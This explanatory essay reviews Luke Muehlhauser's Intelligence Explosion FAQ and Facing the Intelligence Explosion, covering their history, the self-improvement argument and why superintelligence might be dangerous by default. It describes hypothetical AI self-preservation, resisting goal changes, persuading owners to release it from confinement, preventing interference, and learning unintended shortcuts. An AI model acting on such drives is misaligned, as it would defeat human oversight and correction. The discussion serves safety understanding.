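# Luke Muehlhauser's Intelligence Explosion FAQ and Facing the Intelligence Explosion

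## What the two texts are and how beginners came to them

The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* and *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* introduce beginners to the idea that machines will far exceed human intelligence, and that this could end in catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser wrote both between 2011 and 2013, while he worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The FAQ is one long web page with answers to 22 questions. *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* is a short book of 15 chapters, free to read online. Most of the ideas came from others, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute and its main theorist.

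### The idea and its vocabulary

In both texts, Muehlhauser quotes a paragraph that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

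Muehlhauser sets the starting point lower in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, where the machine only needs to surpass humans at designing AI. In his account, it then improves itself faster and better than people could, and each improvement makes it more skilled at finding the next. It ends up vastly more intelligent than the smartest person on Earth and superior to humans at nearly everything.

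That end product is a superintelligence. Muehlhauser takes the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. He admits that "much" and "practically" are vague but keeps the definition. He also borrows his definition of intelligence from the AI researcher Shane Legg, for whom it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". These definitions don't require consciousness. A chess program beats people in one environment, but a machine of greater-than-human intelligence would have to achieve its goals more effectively than people do, and in more kinds of situation, including social ones.

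The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for AI that has a good effect on humanity. The research program of that name had a narrower subject, AI that would stay safe after an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser therefore separates it from machine ethics in general and from the problem of making battlefield robots behave acceptably.

He also allows that greater-than-human intelligence could be reached without programming it directly, by methods such as drugs or genes that improve the brain, and devices that connect a brain to a computer. The most radical is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of all the cells and connections in a human brain. Muehlhauser writes that an emulation running at a million times normal speed could do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. That figure is about a thousand times too high, since a million seconds is under twelve days, and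 the error is still in the FAQ.

### An atheism blogger joins the institute

Muehlhauser had only recently come to believe these ideas when he wrote the two texts. He tells the story in the book's opening chapter, *My Own Story*. After losing his Christian faith, he started a blog about religion, *Common Sense Atheism*, where he enjoyed explaining professional philosophers' papers in plain English. An interest in rationality led him, in mid-2010 as he remembers it, to LessWrong, the community site where Yudkowsky had published hundreds of essays on clear thinking and AI. There he read Good's paragraph. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, found none that persuaded him, and spent the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He was then accepted as a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, quit his job in Los Angeles, moved to Berkeley and was hired.

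Muehlhauser had known of the argument for less than a year when he published the FAQ, and for about a year and a half when the institute made him executive director in November 2011. He said he was promoted "after so little time with the organization" partly because colleagues had seen how readily he changed his mind. He wrote both introductions not long after needing one himself. He had no background in AI research, but he had years of practice explaining academic arguments to a general audience.

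### Publication, and a change of name

The FAQ came first, under the title *Singularity FAQ*. Muehlhauser announced it on LessWrong on 19 April 2011, according to the listings of GreaterWrong (2011), an alternative interface to the site. His post, *Singularity FAQ* (2011), was two or three lines long and drew 35 comments, many of them corrections. One reader said his "nitpick detector" went off at every other sentence and supplied a list. Muehlhauser revised the FAQ as the comments came in. He had written that an AI built to minimize human suffering "would" kill everyone, and changed this to "might". Another reader doubted that beginners would see why a simulated brain could run faster than a real one, so he added a parenthesis explaining that computer circuits communicate much faster than neurons. Both changes survive in the current text. A third reader found it odd to put background material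 on brain implants and similar topics under the heading "How Likely is an Intelligence Explosion?", but it is still there.

The first version had a different opening. Skeptical Science's *Singularity 101*, a post on a sceptic's blog that introduced the Singularity as "the nerd rapture", copied it out. Muehlhauser began by separating three things people meant by the word:

- the intelligence explosion, Good's feedback loop;
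- an "event horizon", past which nobody can predict the future because new kinds of mind are shaping it;
- accelerating change, the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and so keeps getting faster.

He then said that the FAQ was about the first. The current version omits the other two, and its opening question is what the intelligence explosion is. Part of the new answer is nearly identical to a passage in *FAI FAQ draft*, a LessWrong post written to get feedback on a planned FAQ about Friendly AI. Muehlhauser seems to have moved the passage from one project to the other.

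In August 2011 the institute also opened a website, IntelligenceExplosion.com, which MIRI (2011) described as an easy introduction "for laymen and researchers alike". The book is now at that address, but it began separately as *Facing the Singularity*, which Muehlhauser released a chapter at a time. Its discussion page on LessWrong went up on 26 November 2011, according to GreaterWrong's listing for that month, and eventually drew 138 comments. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (MIRI, 2012) credits him with six chapters in December, which became chapters five to ten of the finished book. He was also helping to plan a conference and co-writing a scholarly overview of the same subject that month. The remaining chapters followed in 2012.

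In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI explains on its blog that, as part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. Muehlhauser's texts were retitled too. The ebook came out on 13 April 2013 as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, with buyers choosing the price and the proceeds going to research, as MIRI's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook* (2013) announced. The FAQ became the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

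Dannil, a LessWrong user, objected to the change. He argued that the book is an emotional piece of writing, with a personal journey at the start and a utopia at the end, and that its new title has no emotional pull. He thought "intelligence" sounds geeky to many people and "explosion" sounds bad, while "singularity" had decades of science fiction and the fame of the futurist Ray Kurzweil behind it. He understood that the institute wanted some distance from the hype but thought the old title "would sell more copies". Dannil may well have been right about sales, but the new term names the one argument Muehlhauser wanted to make, and the old one needed explaining in both texts. Muehlhauser had to use the FAQ's first answer to sort out what he did not mean by "singularity", and on the first page of the book he had to explain that his claim did not depend on Kurzweil's vision of accelerating change.

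The renaming was also somewhat inconsistent, which can confuse anyone who looks up the history. The opening of *My Own Story* still uses "Singularity", whereas the blurb on the book's contents page uses "intelligence explosion" for the same event. Some older pages now carry later names. MIRI's progress report from January 2012 has a name that the institute did not take until a year later, and the discussion page of November 2011 appears under the book's 2013 title. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a biography from his time as director, keeps both original titles.

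On the book's "About" page, Muehlhauser credits Florent Berthet with a French translation and David Althaus and Dominik Seitz with a German one.

### A reference page and a short book

The FAQ has four parts. One question covers the basics, nine are about how likely an intelligence explosion is, three are about what it would lead to, and nine are about Friendly AI. Four of the Friendly AI questions are suggestions a newcomer might make: keep the machine in a box, program it not to harm us, program it to maximize pleasure, or teach it morality from examples. Muehlhauser gives reasons to doubt each one.

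When a commenter complained about a repeated phrase in the FAQ, Muehlhauser replied that the point of a FAQ with links to each question is that "not everybody will read the whole FAQ from start to finish". The FAQ has 62 numbered references, ranging from Isaac Asimov's robot stories to a paper on memory in mice, and most answers end with suggestions for further reading.

A notice at the foot of the page reads "up-to-date as of 2013" and adds that the text may not represent the current views of MIRI or Muehlhauser. The text seems older than 2013, since none of its dated references is later than 2011 and one survey of expert opinion is still listed as "forthcoming". The page was last modified on 10 November 2015.

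*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* takes longer to reach its subject. It opens with Muehlhauser's own story, followed by four chapters on rationality, including "Why Spock is Not Rational". The sixth chapter, on how poorly human minds are suited to thinking about AI, is the first to mention AI in its title. The seventh, "Playing Taboo with 'Intelligence'", defines the word, and the ninth, "Plenty of Room Above Us", is about how far beyond the human level a mind could go. Muehlhauser then urges readers not to flinch from the conclusion, warns them not to count on God to rescue them, and explains why human values are complex and fragile. He reaches the intelligence explosion itself only in the thirteenth chapter. The last two chapters cover possible solutions and the utopia that might follow.

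For the chapters on how to think, Muehlhauser draws heavily on Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays. For instance, Yudkowsky recommended "playing taboo", an exercise in which people explain what they mean without using the disputed word. The Kindle edition is 91 pages long, and a Goodreads reviewer estimated that a third of the text was quotation from other articles and posts. He meant it kindly, and called the book an excellent start for anyone who had read nothing from LessWrong.

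### How readers found them

Muehlhauser himself made the plainest recommendation of either text to beginners. In December 2011 he published a guide for would-be researchers on LessWrong, *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), which set out open problems in making advanced AI safe. He told readers who lacked the background for it to spend a few hours on five articles, or "at the very least" to read *Facing the Singularity*. That book was still unfinished, but he described it as shorter and more accessible. His recommendation shows that he placed the book one step below the research literature, though it is not evidence of what anyone else thought of it.

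The FAQ served more as a guide to further reading. Its suggestions included Vernor Vinge's essay on the coming Singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers's long analysis of the argument, Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that most AI systems would share, and Muehlhauser's own bibliography of Friendly AI.

The book sold 1,379 copies between April and November 2013, or roughly 170 a month, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. That figure leaves out everyone who read the chapters free on the web, quite possibly a larger group. These were respectable sales within a small community. MIRI's newsletter had about 10,000 subscribers at the end of that year, and some 65 people, most of them close friends of the organisation, attended its relaunch event in April 2013.

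Goodreads reviews give some idea of who these readers were. Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013) has 183 ratings there, two thirds of them four or five stars, and most of the written reviews date from 2013 and 2014. Several reviewers recommend it to newcomers. One wished he had read it when he first became interested, and thought it probably not worth the time of people who had already read a lot of futurist writing. Another planned to use it to convince others that AI was coming and could be the best thing ever or the worst. A reviewer who worked in software found every point trivial and the style fit for seventh graders. People who rate a book like this on Goodreads mostly sought it out, so the scores are weak evidence of how someone with no prior interest would react.

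By the time the ebook appeared, MIRI was losing interest in this kind of writing. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematical research on Friendly AI in 2013. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser still counted explanation as a form of research, since explaining an idea clearly and finding the relevant sources takes work. But his examples were a scholarly survey of the intelligence explosion and a case study in Friendly AI research, which are very different from a beginner's FAQ.

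MIRI has kept *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* available on a page that suggests a price of $2.99 but lets readers download it for free. The page also includes a stray citation and web link for a different book, Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), so it does not appear to get much attention.

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 and became a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He updated the book's "About" page to mention the new job. There he modestly describes the book as an attempt to explain why he "came to take seriously" the idea of a coming intelligence explosion, and what he thinks people can do to prepare. He retracts nothing there, and only the FAQ carries a warning that his views may have changed.

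## The argument that machines will far surpass human intelligence

Muehlhauser never sets his argument out as a list, but it has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. He defines the word this way in both texts.
2. If science continues, people will build machines as intelligent as themselves. He defends this at length in the book and more cautiously in the FAQ.
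3. Machines can go far beyond the human level. His case for this is mostly in the book.
4. Machines that design AI better than people do will improve themselves, and each improvement will help them find the next. He uses this step in both texts.

In 2012 Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon published a more scholarly version, a chapter called *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. In the book, Muehlhauser makes the bolder claim that AI "must come" if science keeps progressing.

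### What "intelligence" means here

In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011), Muehlhauser compares disputes about machine intelligence to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. One person uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience in someone's head, so their disagreement ends once they explain what they mean.

The FAQ then uses Shane Legg's definition of intelligence. Legg had collected 71 definitions and noticed some common features. Intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, relates to the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to new goals and environments. His own definition combines these features. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007) also expresses the idea mathematically, so that it can apply to machines very different from people.

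Muehlhauser sees a problem with this definition. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more goals in far more environments, but nobody would say he had become more intelligent. So he divides by what the agent spends:

intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

"Optimization power" is the ability to steer the world toward one's goals. Yudkowsky calls the whole ratio "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not have found its own electricity.

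Nobody knows how to measure either part of this ratio. Muehlhauser concedes in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) that the definition is imprecise, but he thinks it is good enough to start with, since engineers worked on self-driving cars for decades without agreeing on what counted as one.

A bigger difficulty is that the ratio doesn't fit the rest of the argument very well. A machine that fills a warehouse with chips might be less efficient than a person and still outdo everyone at everything. Total power matters more than efficiency for who ends up in control, and the FAQ's simpler definition captures that better.

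### Why machines should reach the human level

The book's argument for the second premise is historical. In *Superstition in Retreat*, Muehlhauser recalls that people once explained lightning, disease and madness by magic, and that science replaced those explanations. He expects science to replace the belief that only humans can have general intelligence, too. He argues that intelligence depends on information processing, and that brains aren't the only things that process information.

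He also describes a cartoon from Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which a man frantically tapes up notes listing what only humans can do, and they fall off the wall almost as fast as he puts them up. Machines could not drive cars when Kurzweil published the cartoon, but they could by the time Muehlhauser wrote. Muehlhauser's example of a machine doing science is Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast.

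This is a good argument against the view that human-level AI is impossible in principle. But it doesn't show how long building such an AI will take, and past successes can't show that the remaining problems are of the same kind. Muehlhauser is more careful in MIRI's FAQ, where he writes only that people "may one day" build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI.

He was less successful in guessing how they would do it. The FAQ has three routes to programming general intelligence:

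- imitate the brain, using neural networks or evolutionary algorithms to make dozens of separate components and then piecing them together;
- start from a formal model of perfect intelligence and approximate it. His example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which would need more computing power than all the matter in the universe could provide;
- build a "seed AI" that improves itself without first reaching the human level.

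The routes don't include training one large neural network on an enormous quantity of text, the method behind today's leading systems. The first route comes closest, but it combines many separate components instead of training a single network. The omission doesn't weaken the premise, which doesn't depend on any particular route.

### Five advantages over a brain

Einstein may seem vastly more intelligent than a village idiot, Muehlhauser writes in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, but the gap between the village idiot and a mouse is much larger. In his view evolution stopped at the human level for accidental reasons, such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through the birth canal. A machine would have neither limit. He lists five advantages:

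- **Speed.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, and a machine can send them about four million times faster.
- **Serial depth.** The brain can't rapidly perform a computation that needs more than 100 steps in a row, so it does many things in parallel. A machine can do both.
- **Computational resources.** A skull limits the size of a brain, but an AI could be as big as a building or a city.
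- **Rationality.** Designers could build a machine to form beliefs and pursue goals by something close to the best mathematical methods.
- **Editability.** People can barely observe or change how their own minds work. Machines could rewrite their own algorithms.

The last two advantages apply better to the machines of 2011 than to a large neural network. Such a network picks up its habits of reasoning in training, much of it on human writing, so nobody designs them from the ground up. Its code and weights are easy to copy and alter, but it is hard to know which weights to alter.

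The speed figure is correct, since light travels at about 300 million metres per second, which is four million times 75. But this compares how fast signals travel, not how fast a mind thinks, and the advantage shrinks as the machine grows. A signal moving at 75 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in two milliseconds. A signal moving at the speed of light crosses a 150-metre building in 1/4,000 of that time, but it needs 1/40 of that time to cross a city 15 kilometres wide. A city-sized AI therefore could not get the full speed advantage, at least when its distant parts had to work together.

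The FAQ's figure for whole brain emulation, 31 years of thinking per second, is mistaken and probably comes from confusing a million with a billion. Thirty-one years is about 980 million seconds, so the emulation would have to run roughly a billion times faster than a brain.

The mistake barely affects the argument, because an emulation running a million times faster would still do 31 years of thinking in about 16 minutes. The million-fold speedup is a weaker point, because Muehlhauser supports it only by saying that computer circuits communicate much faster than neurons do. An emulation's speed would also depend on how much calculation each simulated neuron needs.

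### The feedback loop, and why Eurisko stalled

Muehlhauser introduces the feedback loop with a story in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). Two disembodied spirits watch the universe, and for nine billion years almost nothing happens. Then a molecule in a pool of water copies itself. One spirit wonders whether this will lead to squirrels. The other finds the idea absurd, since at the current rate no squirrel would appear until long after the universe had died. But some of the copies contain errors, a few of the errors make better copiers, and evolution begins. Billions of years later it produces humans, whose DNA is nearly the same as a chimpanzee's. A spirit might have guessed that human brains would speed things up by 50%, but humans go on to invent farming, writing, science and iPhones.

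Past rates of progress are a bad guide to future rates when the process producing the progress changes. Evolution searches blindly, while a programmer can look ahead and find in a day what evolution would have missed for billions of years. A machine that understood its own algorithms could also improve the ones it uses to search.

Muehlhauser then quotes Yudkowsky on Eurisko, a program that tried something like this. Eurisko worked with rules of thumb and could modify some of the rules it used to find new ones. The new rules worked better and led to a few more improvements, but then the improvements stopped. Yudkowsky thought this happened because Eurisko was far weaker than the people who had written it. It could make only a limited number of improvements, and once it had used them up, it wasn't clever enough to find others. He expects a young AI to stall in the same way, so programmers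 must keep improving it until its own improvements are large enough to lead to more.

If a program makes itself 10% better and each gain leads to another half as large (5%, 2.5% and so on), the gains never add up to more than 20%. If each gain is instead slightly larger than the one before, the total has no limit. Eurisko's gains shrank, as in the first case, and the argument depends on some future machine's gains growing, as in the second.

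The book offers no evidence about where the line is. Yudkowsky took up that question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which examines how much smarter a mind can become by working to improve itself, and whether the gains shrink or accelerate as it uses them to improve itself further. One of his clues was the steady growth of our ancestors' brains. Brains use a lot of energy, so he took this growth as a sign that additional brain tissue was becoming more and more useful, presumably because its wiring was improving. This is suggestive at best, since evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than skill at designing minds.

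The loop also requires a machine that tries to improve itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon explain in their 2012 chapter that a machine might do this without being told to, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

### Forecasts, then and now

In the FAQ, Muehlhauser warns that predicting the future is "risky business" and then collects other people's predictions. The main ones were these:

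| Who | What they predicted | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Human-level AI | By 2030 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion | By 2060 |
| David Chalmers | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% likely by 2100 |
| Michael Nielsen, quantum computing expert | Intelligence explosion | 0.2% to about 70% likely by 2100 |
| 26 contributors to technology reports, 2005 | Human-level AI | Median of 2085 |
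| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Human-level AI | 41% said never |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | Superintelligence, given massive new funding | 50% by 2045, 90% by 2100 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |

These are forecasts of different events, and some of the groups were far from neutral. Muehlhauser himself notes that attendees of AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, already tended to think it could come soon. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 such predictions in 2012 and found that the experts contradicted one another. They also argued that there were strong theoretical reasons to expect such forecasts to be poor.

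METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR put it at about 50 minutes for the best models and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

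Models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Choosing what to work on is a large part of research, so this weakness matters for the feedback loop.

Forecasters have still moved their dates much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, which is close to the FAQ's starting point for an intelligence explosion. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, Kurzweil's forecast was the closest in the table,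 and most of the others were decades too late.

### Could a machine really think?

The FAQ briefly addresses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Muehlhauser answers that an intelligence explosion doesn't need a classical computer, since some other kind of machine might work. This reply is weak because the advantages he lists in the book, such as fast signals and editable code, are those of ordinary computers, and a different kind of machine might not have them. A better answer is that ordinary computers now do some of the work of AI researchers.

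John Searle and Ned Block argued that certain kinds of machine could not have a mind. Muehlhauser replies that, to surpass human intelligence, a machine needs only to solve problems better than people do in many unpredictable environments, whether or not it is conscious. He quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether a machine can really think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. This reply works given the definition of intelligence in both texts, because the machine would be just as capable even if Searle and Block were right about minds.

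Muehlhauser also mentions people who suspect that hidden obstacles will slow or stop progress, but he has no answer to them.

### Does progress come from one mind or a whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson specifically doubted the fourth premise. In 2008 he debated it with Yudkowsky in blog posts that MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries, and asked what it would take to convince an investor to back it.

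Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By Hanson's account, Engelbart had the right idea, a skilled team and a long head start, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds could do without such a community.

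Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A computer mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that redesigns itself changes the designer. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs had more of this advantage than human teams.

Muehlhauser's own story of the spirits gives Hanson some support, because nearly every step after the human brain appears, such as farming, trade, writing and specialised professions, depends on many people. Yudkowsky could reply that chimpanzees had just as much time and developed none of these. Both points are fair, and we can't tell from history which factor mattered more, because humans had better brains and larger communities at the same time.

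In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) called Robin Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a "local" explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with tiny resources and overtake everyone else. Hanson objected mainly to that local version. In his printed reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, he accepted that humanity's descendants could be far more capable than we are, and he thought it mattered little whether they were machines.

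In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding doubts that there would be an intelligence explosion. He argues that people already use their best machines to design better ones, and that some of those machines have long had superhuman abilities. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam: Intel designs its chips on computers that run on its earlier chips. Despite this feedback loop, Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of other resources, such as hardware or energy. He thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

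He also thinks the definition of intelligence hides the problem, because it covers the whole ability to achieve goals and makes it easy to forget that cleverness is only one part of that ability. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy.

The best evidence on this dispute comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic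 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling is far more than Eurisko managed, and it counts against the idea that returns must diminish early. It is less of a problem for Hanson, because Anthropic is a large company and its models depend on chips and electricity from the rest of the economy. A shortage of either could still slow the loop.

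## The argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default

Muehlhauser thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases, end food shortages and help prevent nuclear war if it had the right goals. He expects it to have the wrong goals unless its makers first solve a very hard problem, so he considers disaster the default outcome.

Muehlhauser argues that intelligence brings power, and that a powerful machine with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and protect itself. The machine acts on the goal it has, even if its makers intended a different one. Human values are so complex that the makers will probably leave something out. One omission could ruin the outcome, and nothing guarantees that humanity would be rescued.

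### Power, and goals that serve almost any purpose

In MIRI's FAQ, Muehlhauser answers the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun or a lot of money by arguing that intelligence produced both. In the book chapter *Intelligence Explosion*, he compares people facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees watching humans invent farming, science and guns. The chimpanzees can't negotiate, and their future depends on what the humans want. The comparison makes it plausible that a large enough gap in ability would determine who is in control. It doesn't show how fast a machine could get that far ahead, and Hanson's and Vinding's doubts about that apply here too.

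Muehlhauser doesn't expect a superintelligence to hate anyone. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example in this literature, will make more of them if it has more metal and energy, becomes smarter, and isn't switched off or given a different goal. The same things would help a machine trying to cure cancer. Muehlhauser therefore expects any superintelligence to improve itself, reason as well as it can, keep its original goals, acquire resources and protect itself. These are instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving other goals. He took the idea from Steve Omohundro.

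Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the idea into two claims. His "orthogonality thesis" is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count grains of sand. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that certain intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

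"Many" is weaker than Muehlhauser's "no matter what its goals are", and easier to defend. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. A machine whose only goal was to answer its current question would have little reason to preserve itself afterwards. He also describes cases in which an agent would change its own final goals, for instance so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

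### The burning building

Muehlhauser calls the next step "literalness". A superintelligence will decide by the mechanisms it has, "not the hopes its designers had in mind". His main illustration is the Outcome Pump, a device Yudkowsky imagined in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007).

The pump is a mindless device containing a tiny time machine that resets time until a suitable outcome occurs. The user sets the probability of a reset after each outcome. If that probability is 99% after a coin lands heads and 1% after it lands tails, time continues after only 1% of heads but 99% of tails, which raises the odds of tails from 1:1 to 99:1.

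The pump's owner is in a wheelchair, and his mother is inside a burning building. In Yudkowsky's version, the owner shows the pump her photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and throws her body through the air, far from the centre, which makes a reset unlikely.

Muehlhauser continues the story in *Value is Complex and Fragile*. The owner presses a Regret Button, which rolls back time, and asks that his mother get out without an explosion. She falls from a window and breaks her neck. After a dozen more attempts, he asks that she be sitting comfortably beside him within ten minutes, with no physical or mental damage. All thirteen firemen rush into the building at once. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

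The owner never thought "rescue my mother without maiming a dozen firemen" until he saw the firemen being maimed. Nobody can list every possible disaster in advance, because no brain has room for a separate statement about each one. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Yudkowsky's original has no firemen or repeated attempts. In it, the Regret Button doesn't undo anything; the pump just makes futures in which someone presses the button extremely unlikely, and a flaming beam crushes the owner as he reaches for it. This is a better picture of the danger because it shows why the machine would prevent interference. Muehlhauser's version is easier to follow, but it lets the owner try again a dozen times, even though Muehlhauser himself warns that humanity may not get a second chance.

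Muehlhauser quotes Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) to argue that omitting even one human value could be fatal, which doesn't follow from the complexity of human values alone. The essay describes a mind that has almost every human value except a dislike of boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind lacks only the value of conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

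These are illustrations more than forecasts. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares write that they don't find the boredom case plausible, since engineers who could instil every value except novelty could almost surely also keep the machine from acting too soon.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) looks to psychology for firmer evidence that human values are complex. In one experiment it describes, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Very few men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring it. People who know their own preferences so poorly would struggle to specify them for a machine.

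The chapter "No God to Save Us" argues against the hope that things will work out anyway, and Muehlhauser repeats in *The AI Problem, with Solutions* that "nothing in physics prohibits very bad outcomes". This is a reason not to rule out a bad outcome, but not a reason to expect one. He adds that nothing in physics prohibits wonderful outcomes either.

### Proposed fixes, and a story about tanks

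In MIRI's FAQ, Muehlhauser gives three objections to the common suggestion of confining the machine and only letting it answer questions. Its owners would be tempted to give it more access because it could then do more for them, it might talk them into it, and other groups would soon build machines of their own. The last objection is the strongest, since it holds even if one group's confinement works perfectly.

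Another suggestion is to add rules against harming people. If the rules sit outside the machine's goals, it will treat them as obstacles, and people will have to outwit a superintelligence to keep them in place. If avoiding harm is one of its goals, people don't have to outwit it, but somebody has to define "harm". A machine that took harm to mean pain could alter people so that they felt none. Muehlhauser compares a list of forbidden actions to a cake recipe that starts by ruling out avocados and toasters.

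A machine told to maximize pleasure could rewire human brains so that people are happiest sitting in jars, which is easier than running a utopia. Muehlhauser and Helm find the same problem with the goal of satisfying people's desires. Desires conflict, both between people and within one person, so the easiest solution might be to make everyone want nothing except to lie on the ground.

The suggestion closest to how companies now train AI is to teach morality from examples. Human judges would rate thousands of actions, and the machine would work out the principles behind the ratings. Muehlhauser points out that the judges would disagree, and that examples from today's world might not suit a world transformed by a superintelligence. He also worries that the machine would learn a pattern that only happens to fit the examples, rather than the principle behind the ratings.

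He explains this worry with a parable. Researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a machine on half of each set, and it classifies the other half perfectly, but it does badly on new photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the machine had learned to recognize the weather.

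The story probably isn't true, and its details vary. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a version in which the tanks were photographed in sunny weather. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected versions going back to 1992. In some, the machine distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones, and in others it detects the time of day or how the film was developed. Gwern traces the legend to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The LessWrong post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* includes an email in which Fredkin recalls suggesting, after a talk about a network that detected tanks, that it had only picked up the difference between a sunny day and a cloudy one. Gwern also found a real tank-recognition project from the early 1960s, but its researchers had taken care to correct for brightness, and there is no record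 of the famous failure.

The tank story is a legend, but its lesson is sound, and Gwern recommends illustrating it with real examples instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions two. A program rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right. A system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

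### What Muehlhauser proposed instead

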